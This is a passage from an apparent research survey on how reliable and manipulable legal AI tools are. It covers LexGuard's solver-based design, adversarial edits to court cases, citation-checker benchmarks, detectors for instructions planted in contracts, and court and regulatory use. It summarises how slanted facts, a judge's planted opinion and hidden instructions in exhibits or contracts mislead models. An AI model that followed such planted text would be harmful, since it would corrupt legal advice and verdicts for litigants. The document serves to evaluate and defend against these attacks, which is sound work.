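1. Before any case arrives, a language model translates the statutes into formal conditions. An "article guard" tests whether a case falls within a statute's general scope. A "clause guard" tests the details, such as mental state, harm, amounts and exceptions. Automatic checks then look for contradictory or overly broad rules, and trials on known cases show whether the right rules apply.
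2. Two agents, both running on GPT-5.2, read the case. The prosecution agent looks for facts and statutes that support liability, and the defence agent looks for missing elements and exceptions. They also debate statutes that are easily confused.
3. A language model matches the extracted facts to the conditions of the proposed statutes.
4. A solver called Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, discards the statutes whose conditions fail. If the facts or proposals conflict, it identifies the conflict and the system tries again.
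5. A language model writes up the result, under instructions not to reanalyse the case.

Each rule has the form:

ArticleGuard ∧ ClauseGuard ⇒ Penalty

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the penalty range follows only if both guards hold.

For the factory fire, two simplified rules might be:

- **Arson:** starts a fire ∧ endangers public security ∧ intends the fire
- **Accident:** breaks a safety rule at work ∧ causes serious damage ∧ does not intend the damage

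The agents should report that the worker broke a safety rule, that a fire caused serious damage, and that he did not intend it. The arson rule then fails because he lacked intent, and the accident rule holds. The table shows how edits affect the result.

| Change | "Intends the fire", as extracted | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | False | Accident |
| "It was a fine day" | False | Accident |
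| A judge thinks it was arson | False, if the agents ignore the opinion | Accident |
| The worker sets the fire on purpose | True | Arson |
| None, but an agent confuses breaking the rule on purpose with intending the fire | True | Arson, wrongly |

The weather can't affect the solver because no rule has a condition for it. But the solver has no access to the original case, so it can't detect the misreading in the last row and would reach the wrong verdict through valid logic.

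The published design risks that misreading because Chen and colleagues' formal scheme attaches a mental state to the suspect rather than to a particular act or result. The worker was deliberate about the breach and careless about the fire, and a label of "intentional" or "negligent" doesn't show whether it refers to the breach or the fire.

### What the solver added

Chen and colleagues tested LexGuard on real Chinese judgments, removing one part at a time to find out which parts mattered. The table gives the F1 scores.

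| Version | General provisions | Specific provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full LexGuard | 39.3% | 79.0% |
| Without the defence agent | 37.9% | 69.6% |
| Without debate over similar statutes | 29.1% | 67.5% |
| Without the solver | 25.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 30.7% | 69.9% |

Removing the solver, which checks the agents' proposals, did the most harm. Without it, the system scored about nine points below plain GPT-5.2 on specific provisions.

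The size of the overall gain is uncertain. In the paper's main comparison on the same collection, GPT-5.2 alone scores 75.5% on specific provisions rather than 69.9%, so LexGuard's lead is under four points instead of about nine. The gain in that comparison came from precision, the share of listed statutes that applied, which rose from 70.7% to 81.0%. LexGuard found slightly fewer of the applicable statutes (77.1%, compared with 81.1%), as one would expect from a filter.

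On the tests described in earlier sections, the published scores are:

| Test | Score | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material edits | Overall | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Material edits | Exactly the right statutes | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Confusable statutes | Exactly right when one applied | 58.6% | 88.7% |
| Confusable statutes | Missed an applicable statute | 39.4% | 9.7% |
| Confusable statutes | Chose an inapplicable one | 6.4% | 1.6% |
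| Attacks | Attack success rate | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Attacks | Invariance | 0.06 | 0.26 |

The improvement is clearest with confusable statutes, where the task is to compare similar sets of conditions, as the solver does. Even there, LexGuard missed the applicable statute in all four cases in the safety accidents group, which is the closest in subject to the factory fire. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the average may not hold for every crime.

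On average, a case required 10.3 calls to the language model, took 107 seconds and cost 8 cents. The cost is therefore unlikely to stop a court or law firm from using such a system, but nearly two minutes is a long wait in a conversation.

### Why attacks still succeed

In the published scores, half of the attacks on cases LexGuard had answered correctly still succeeded, and the list of statutes changed in 74% of all attacked cases. Attack success fell from 0.56 to 0.50, but that difference is well within the uncertainty of GPT-5.2's score, which may be based on only 16 cases.

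The paper's breakdown of LexGuard's results casts doubt on even that small gain. It divides them into eight groups by collection and type of attack. The attacks' success rate is at least 50% in every group, with an unweighted average of about 66%, which would make LexGuard worse than plain GPT-5.2. The groups contain very few initially correct answers, however, so the breakdown doesn't prove this. LexGuard's F1 under attack is between 29% and 35% in these groups, but 56% in the summary. The two sets of results are incompatible, so the summary is not reliable evidence that LexGuard protects against attacks.

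The design might give weak protection because the planted text reaches the agents, which are language models, before the solver runs. If the text leads them to report a false fact or omit a statute, the solver reasons from the corrupted version. The prompt that fills in the fields for each statute is another weakness, because it tells the model to choose "the most reasonable default" when information is missing. The solver may then receive a guess when the missing information should have defeated the charge.

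In the case of the man who sold two grams of methamphetamine, two errors passed every check. Both agents made the mistake described earlier about his past convictions, and both said he gave himself up, though the case description says the police arrested him. The solver accepted both errors. Two agents with opposed roles offer little protection when they run on the same model and misread the same sentence. The published instructions for how the defence agent chooses statutes also tell it to support the prosecution, which may be a misprint.

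*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, which ran on GPT-4o and o4-mini. That version produced a sentence of two years for the same man, while the court had given him one year and two months. It also applied the article on recidivism, which would tend to lengthen the sentence but may not account for the difference.

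LexGuard also covers only statutes. Chen and colleagues leave precedent and deliberately vague rules for future work. Even the accident rule requires someone to decide what counts as "serious" damage. A program can apply a threshold of a million yuan consistently, but if the law sets no figure, choosing one is a legal judgment that the solver can't verify.

### Training and debate

Hu and colleagues conclude that prompts can't solve the problem and that developers should build legal knowledge and reasoning into training. Their evidence is mixed. Farui, the only legal model in the test, had the lowest PDR when the prompt contained the wrong statute, a leading question or legal synonyms. But a judge's opinion cut its accuracy by 34.6%, a larger drop than for any other model except LLaMA3. That drop was 22 percentage points larger than the one caused by a pupil's opinion, the widest such gap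 among the five models. Legal training may have made Farui more likely to follow judges as well as statutes, but with only one legal model, the test can't separate the effect of legal training from differences in size and design.

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou found a similar split in SaulLM-54B, another legal model. It scored highest of 21 models at detecting citation errors (75.6 out of 100) but scored only 3.8 when it had to supply the citations from memory. Training aimed at one weakness can also fail on a closely related one. As described earlier, training on pairs of guilty and innocent cases taught Qwen3-8B to recognise added excuses, but afterwards it convicted more often when evidence was missing.

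LexGuard provides the most direct evidence on debate. Adding the defence agent and the argument over similar statutes improved the full system, but only with the solver in place. Debate also lets the advocates' skill influence the verdict. In Suttle and Lillis's simulated appeals, the more skilful advocate usually won. A fair test would give each side the same model and the same amount of text. It would then compare the result with several independent answers from one model, to check that the benefit came from the disagreement and not just from the extra computation.

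### Checking citations

A citation checker works on finished text, so it can catch an invented case whether a person or a model produced it. *Who Checks the Citations?* introduced LePhantomCite, a test of such checkers. It has 1,300 short texts, 1,000 of them excerpts from United States appellate briefs filed before 2022. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts: non-existent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false descriptions of what a court decided. The other 300 texts are language models' descriptions of court decisions.

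| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without searching | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with legal and web search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same search tools | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A law clerk who will check every flag might prefer GPT-5. A court should not penalise lawyers based on either model's flags without a human check. Real filings probably contain fewer errors than these excerpts, which would make an even larger share of the flags false.

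Some false alarms arise because the free database CourtListener is incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup there could not find, and Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as errors, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5. Page numbers were the hardest to check. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong ones, partly because many free copies of judgments lack the official page numbers, a problem that a better model would not solve. The checkers also found more than ten real citation errors that the original lawyers had made.

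GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and reached its limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of excerpts. Most excerpts had only a few citations, but the longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000.

Finding the case is not enough, because a real case may not support the claim. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a one-sentence claim about it, then asked them whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The 3,396 claims were machine-generated variations on the summaries that lawyers put in brackets after a citation.

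| Model | Contradicted claims accepted | Unmentioned claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0% | 12.6% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.7% | 13.4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% | 11% |

All seven models accepted claims more often when the decision didn't mention them than when it contradicted them. The models did worst on claims that the court had relied on a precedent it never cited, classifying only 72% of them correctly on average. These errors are dangerous for a lawyer because nothing in the decision conflicts with the false claim.

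Gemini 3 Flash also helped to build the test, which may have given it an advantage. A few of the labels are open to dispute. For example, one claim describes an offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, while the decision gives only the statute number. Demir and Canbaz count accepting this claim as an error because the words aren't in the text, but a lawyer who looked up the statute would accept it.

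One suggested defence is to combine several models, because few claims fooled all of them. But a simple majority vote would have been less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash alone, which was right on 97% of the claims. At least four of the seven models were wrong on 4.65% of the claims, so the vote would have been right on about 95%.

### Telling a model not to guess

Another defence is meant to stop models from producing false citations. Chen, Yin and Zhou told three small open models that if they were uncertain of a citation, they should say they could not verify it rather than guess. The table shows how often a failed answer still gave a specific but unreliable citation.

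| Model | Normal prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The instruction helped two of the models but had almost no effect on Mistral. Even Llama, which improved the most, gave unreliable citations in more than 60% of its failures.

This experiment can't measure how often the cautious instruction suppresses correct citations, because the models almost never produced any under either prompt. Demir's test with missing holdings, described earlier, suggests that the loss can be substantial, since the most cautious model rejected about a quarter of the right answers. A better trial of the instruction would mix famous cases that the model can cite correctly with obscure ones that it can't, and count both the invented citations it prevents and the correct ones it suppresses.

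### Detecting planted instructions in contracts

A detector can scan a document for planted instructions before the main model reads it. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested 11 small specialised detectors on 683 commercial contracts from a private collection and 510 from a public one. All three researchers work for the company Ivo AI.

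At their default settings, the detectors raised false alarms on between 0% and 92.4% of the private contracts, and two flagged every public contract. When limited to 1% false alarms, the best detector found 38.0% of the planted instructions in the private collection and 31.5% in the public one. A list of five text patterns found 22.2%, with false alarms on at most 0.3% of contracts.

General-purpose language models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised false alarms on 1.7% of the private contracts and 5.0% of the public ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 raised none. When Opus reviewed only the contracts that Haiku had flagged, the pair caught 90.0% of the planted instructions in the private collection with no false alarms, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus on every contract.

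The rates for the Claude models appear to be based on 60 contracts, since 1.67% is one in 60. If so, a measured false-alarm rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The detection rates also apply only to instructions the researchers prepared in advance. An opponent can keep trying new wordings, so a 10% miss rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

### The steps that remain exposed

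Each defence protects a different part of the argument:

| Defence | Where it acts | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the right statute | Law | Slanted facts, leading questions and opinions |
| LexGuard's solver | Application of statutes to facts | Extraction of the facts, and any rule based on precedent |
| Citation checker | Cited law, in finished text | False facts, faulty reasoning and authorities nobody cited |
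| Instruction not to guess | Law the model supplies from memory | False law that somebody else supplies |
| Contract detector | Instructions that dictate a conclusion | Misleading facts or law that contain no instruction |
| Legal training | Potentially every step | Opinions from a judge, in Farui's case |

The facts have the weakest protection. LexGuard calls for a supporting passage for each fact, but its agents still recorded an arrest as a surrender. An additional check that would take little effort is to show a person each fact that decided the verdict, next to the passage it came from. In the factory fire case, that person would check one line, which states whether the worker intended the fire.

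None of these studies tests several defences together. Multiplying the defences' miss rates as if they were independent would be wrong, because most of the defences depend on a language model reading the text correctly, and a passage that misleads one model may mislead another.

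## Using language models for legal advice and in court

The worker in the factory fire case might ask a chatbot whether he could face an arson charge. His lawyer might use a research tool to find the rule on negligence, and the court might use a model to draft its judgment. These settings differ in who can alter what the model reads and who might notice an error.

| Setting | Who can alter the input | Steps most exposed | Who could notice |
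|---|---|---|---|
| A person without a lawyer | The user, usually by accident | Question, facts, conclusion | The opponent or the judge, after filing |
| A lawyer with a research or review tool | The search system, or an opponent who wrote the document | Law, facts, conclusion | The lawyer, by reading the sources |
| A court or agency | Every party to the case | All five | The other parties, if they can see what the model read |

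### People without a lawyer

Lou and Shin report that at least one party represented itself in 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019, and in about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in state courts each year. They also say that 98% of tenants in New York eviction proceedings had no lawyer in 2013, but they cite a 2010 report for this, so either the year or the source is wrong.

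They argue that legal benchmarks are poor evidence of how well models would serve these people, because lawyers have already prepared the questions. They distinguish legal reasoning, which applies the law to a well-formed question, from lawyering, which includes turning a client's story into such a question. A benchmark score is therefore an upper bound on performance. Access to justice depends on the lower bound, which is how well a model performs when given the story as the client tells it. Lou and Shin's small test with typing errors and padding was a first attempt to measure this lower bound.

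Lay accounts differ from lawyers' accounts. Lou and Shin cite a survey in which federal judges and court clerks said that lay filings were commonly hard to read, left out material facts or buried them in a long narrative. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay drafts lower overall, with some exceptions in both directions.

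Missing facts may be the most dangerous of these problems, because the text contains no error for the model to detect. Suppose the worker writes, "I skipped the safety step on purpose and the plant burned down." He leaves out that he never meant to start a fire, because that seems obvious to him. A careful adviser would ask whether he meant to. In research outside law that Lou and Shin cite, models silently assumed the missing details 41.1% of the time.

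Lou and Shin also predict that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because the improvements would mainly help users who can ask a well-formed question. This is plausible when users leave out facts, which a better model would still lack, but less so when they misspell words, since heavy garbling did not lower the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on English exam questions.

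Chatbots may still be worth using because the alternative is often no advice at all. Few of those New York tenants were choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer. A model that is right most of the time could help someone who would otherwise guess or not turn up in court. *Who Checks the Citations?* cites a 2025 bankruptcy ruling for the view that people without lawyers could benefit most from AI.

The strength of this case depends on how much harm the wrong answers do. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that he can't use email to object to an eviction, he may give up a home he could have kept. Without any advice, he might have sent the email. He is also poorly equipped to notice the mistake. Mik (2024) argues in *Caveat Lector* that less competent users detect fewer false statements, and that fluent text discourages checking.

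Checking whether a case exists is also harder in some countries than in others. A Canadian tribunal observed that it takes only a simple search on CanLII, a free national database. The United States has no free database that is as complete.

Exam scores can't show whether self-represented people do better with a chatbot than without one. A trial could test this by giving some of them a chatbot and others the court's usual leaflets, then comparing missed deadlines, dismissed claims and case outcomes.

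### Lawyers and their research tools

A lawyer can read the sources, but needs to know how often a tool gets them wrong. Some errors arise when a lawyer asks an honest question about unaltered documents. Others arise because something, such as a bad search result or an opponent's drafting, has altered the input. Published error rates for commercial tools mostly measure the first kind.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked three commercial research tools 202 questions between March and May 2024 and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, so an answer could count even if the case it cited was real.

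| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% |

Practical Law's hallucination rate in the last column is close to Lexis+ AI's only because Practical Law so often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with nearly half for each of the other two tools. Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. The scoring involved judgment, and when a fourth reviewer rescored 48 answers, the new labels matched the original ones 85.4% of the time.

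Some errors involved overruled cases. Lexis+ AI described a California decision as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case flagged as overruled. If so, this safeguard removed the citation that would have led a lawyer to the error.

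The tools did best on questions with false premises, where general chatbots had often failed. But there were only 22 such questions, and they were the only ones for which Magesh and colleagues also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

These products have changed since the test. LexisNexis released a new version soon afterward, and *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), published on the legal research site LLRX, advises caution in applying the results today. The peer-reviewed version that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025 is still the main study of these tools for general research.

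In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all fifty states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state runs a programme that lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from a survey by lawyers at the United States Department of Labor. Lexis+ AI got 64% right and Westlaw AI 58%, compared with 83% for STARA, a research system that some of the team had helped build.

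The two commercial tools made opposite errors. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that existed. Westlaw AI found 91%, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched its 58% accuracy. That accuracy therefore shows almost no ability to distinguish states that have a provision from states that don't.

The answer key also omitted valid provisions. Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false alarms and found that 135 were real provisions that the government's lawyers had missed. Correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way. On three questions that they checked closely, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false alarms were correct. If that share held throughout, Westlaw AI's accuracy would rise by less than four points. Westlaw AI also accepted only 300 characters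 per query, so it received less context than the others.

Afane and colleagues also repeated 24 questions, asking about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Lexis+ AI changed half of its answers. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to every question both times, and seven of those answers were wrong.

The benchmarking company Vals AI got a more favourable result. LawSites reports in *Vals AI's latest benchmark finds legal and general AI now outperform lawyers* (2025) that the products tested were at least as accurate as lawyers on legal research. But Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the test put 200 questions to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, and did not include the market leaders. It therefore can't show whether Westlaw and Lexis have improved.

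Models also invent citations when nobody has tampered with their input. *Who Checks the Citations?* gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, meaning that the case didn't exist or the name didn't match the reference. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false citation in a document with ten would be 12% at the lower rate and 49% at the higher one. Newer models also tend to cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

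A real case cited for something it doesn't support is harder to catch. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer may sound reasonable and cite a real case that doesn't say what the tool claims.

Neither Magesh and colleagues nor Afane and colleagues planted misleading text in the documents that the tools searched, so the error rates they reported don't show how the same products would handle an altered regulation or an instruction hidden in an opponent's contract. Contract review is particularly exposed to this kind of tampering because the other side often writes the document.

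A second model can help a lawyer decide which answers to read most closely. Demir accepted the holding chosen by Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model, pplx-decider, chose the same one. This reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of items but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. The check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as an unnecessary review, which is almost certainly true in a court filing. Demir had removed the right authority from 31% of the items, and the benefit would be smaller if it were missing less often.

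### Courts and agencies

When a court uses a model, both parties supply the text it reads and want to influence the result. One party can slant the facts, cite a repealed rule, repeatedly claim that the answer is obvious, or hide an instruction in an exhibit. The other party has the strongest motive to look for this manipulation, but can do so only if it sees the same files, including any hidden text, and knows what the court asked the model to do with them.

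Linna and Linna note that judges have to deliver a judgment even when the law is unclear. A model built to do the same would always have to commit to an answer, which is the behaviour Demir observed in testing when the right holding was missing. A drafting tool can avoid this by leaving the point open for the judge.

Weak evidence is a separate problem, because the case then depends on the burden of proof. If the prosecution can't prove that the worker intended the fire, he is not guilty of arson. A model that assumes the most likely explanation when proof is missing would take away that protection, even if nobody had tampered with the file.

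Linna and Linna recommend starting with simple cases and expanding later. But a party's account can make a difficult case look simple, so a person who has read both sides' documents should decide which cases are simple before anyone uses the model.

Most documented incidents are ordinary failures. Demir cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for a point it didn't support. Some matters concern judges' own orders. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

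The database counts hallucinations that somebody discovered. It can't show how often parties try to manipulate a court's model, because a slanted account or a planted opinion needn't involve a false citation.

Agencies can do harm on a larger scale by applying one mistake to many people. Afane and colleagues asked which states may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI named 21 states that were not on the official list, and only one had this power. In some cases the tool had misread laws on deductions for child support. An agency that relied on the other 20 answers would take money without legal authority from unemployed people, many of whom would have no lawyer to object.

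### What the rules require

In the United States, the person who files a document remains responsible for it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Courts have been stricter about citations. Demir cites *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, for the rule that lawyers must read and verify every authority they cite, whatever its source. Appeal courts have punished breaches with fees, fines and referrals to the bar.

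Some states are writing the duty into their rules. The State Bar of California has proposed that lawyers' duty of candour expressly include checking that authorities exist and are accurate, but Demir lists the change as not yet adopted. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Since September 2025, California has also required its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address false output.

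These duties deal mainly with false authorities. A lawyer could comply with them and still rely on a genuine statute that doesn't apply, or on a summary that a leading question has distorted. Sanctions also come only after the opponent, a clerk or the judge has found the problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that courts consider themselves poorly placed to do this checking.

The European Union's AI Act regulates some systems before anyone uses them. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The list also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A chatbot for tenants or a law firm's research tool doesn't fall under this heading unless its provider intends it for such use. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision.

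Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses. An instruction hidden in a filing seems to fit that description, although a litigant is entitled to file documents and so may not count as unauthorised. A one-sided account of the facts is harder to classify because advocacy is legitimate. The article sets no limit on how many answers may change after an irrelevant edit, so providers and courts need tests to make the requirement specific.

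The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### What to test before relying on a tool

A useful test would edit every step of the argument, pairing an edit that should leave the answer unchanged with one that should change it. For a tool that names the crime in cases like the factory fire, the pairs might look like this:

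| Step | The answer should stay the same | The answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask whether it was "arson or another crime" | Ask which crime the plant's manager committed |
| Law | Add a statute on tax evasion | Supply a real amendment that was in force on the day and changes the rule |
| Facts | Rename the factory | Have the worker set the fire on purpose |
| Reasoning | Insert an argument that confuses the breach with the fire | Insert a sound argument where the tool is normally wrong |
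| Conclusion | Add a judge's opinion in favour of arson | None; add a correct opinion as a control |

Lawyers from the jurisdiction concerned should confirm the right answer to each edited case without seeing the original. The testers should then run every version several times to separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation between runs. They should report each step separately, because a tool that never fails at four steps but fails 40% of the time at the fifth has an average failure rate of only 8%.

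Even if a tool makes no errors in 300 cases at one step, its true error rate could still be about 1%. Testing the 300 original cases and ten edited versions of each, five times apiece, would take 16,500 runs. At LexGuard's eight cents per case, the runs would cost about $1,320. Lawyers would need 500 hours to check the 3,000 edits at ten minutes each, so their time would be the main expense.

The answer key should specify a date as well as a jurisdiction. Many of the errors that Afane and colleagues attributed to STARA's reasoning involved expired rules that are still printed in the state's code, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. The question didn't specify whether such rules counted. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* recommends that testers also consider the stage of the proceedings, the status of the source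 and any authority that the tool left out.

Tests for the three settings need different additions. Tests of a tool for the public should use real accounts from laypeople, with facts missing, and reward the tool for asking about those facts. Tests of a lawyer's tool should include outdated search results and documents written by an opponent. For a court's tool, testers should act as a determined litigant, try many wordings on each case and count the case as a failure if any of them works.

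The test should include the people who will use the tool. Testers can plant known errors in the tool's output and record how many the users catch, then estimate how many would reach a filing or a judgment. They should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, the search system or the instructions, because earlier results may no longer hold.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

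Hu and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024 on Chinese criminal cases with four possible answers. Each of these limits how far their results apply to current tools in other legal settings.

The multiple-choice format may exaggerate errors, because the model can't flag a suspect statute, but it also hides faults that appear only in longer work, such as invented cases.

The kind of law tested matters because crimes in Chinese law have written elements that a model can compare with the facts. Many disputes in common-law countries depend on precedent, or on standards such as reasonableness, where lawyers may disagree about whether an edit changes the answer. The experiments with altered European regulations test reasoning about how one act affects another. Models followed misleading law in both sets of experiments, so the weakness is probably not limited to one legal system, though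 it could be much larger or smaller in others.

Newer models may still have this problem, since slanted wording changed most of GPT-5.4's verdicts in Indian cases. Demir's test includes models available in October 2026, but it covers only the law step, so it doesn't show how those models would respond to an edited fact or a judge's opinion.

Commercial products also add search systems, hidden instructions and filters to a model, so knowing which model a product uses is not enough to predict how it will behave. The same company owns Westlaw's research tool and Ask Practical Law AI, yet Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers far more often. A court in Ohio could use the Chinese experiments to choose which edits to try on its own drafting tool, but it would have to test that tool to learn how many answers change.
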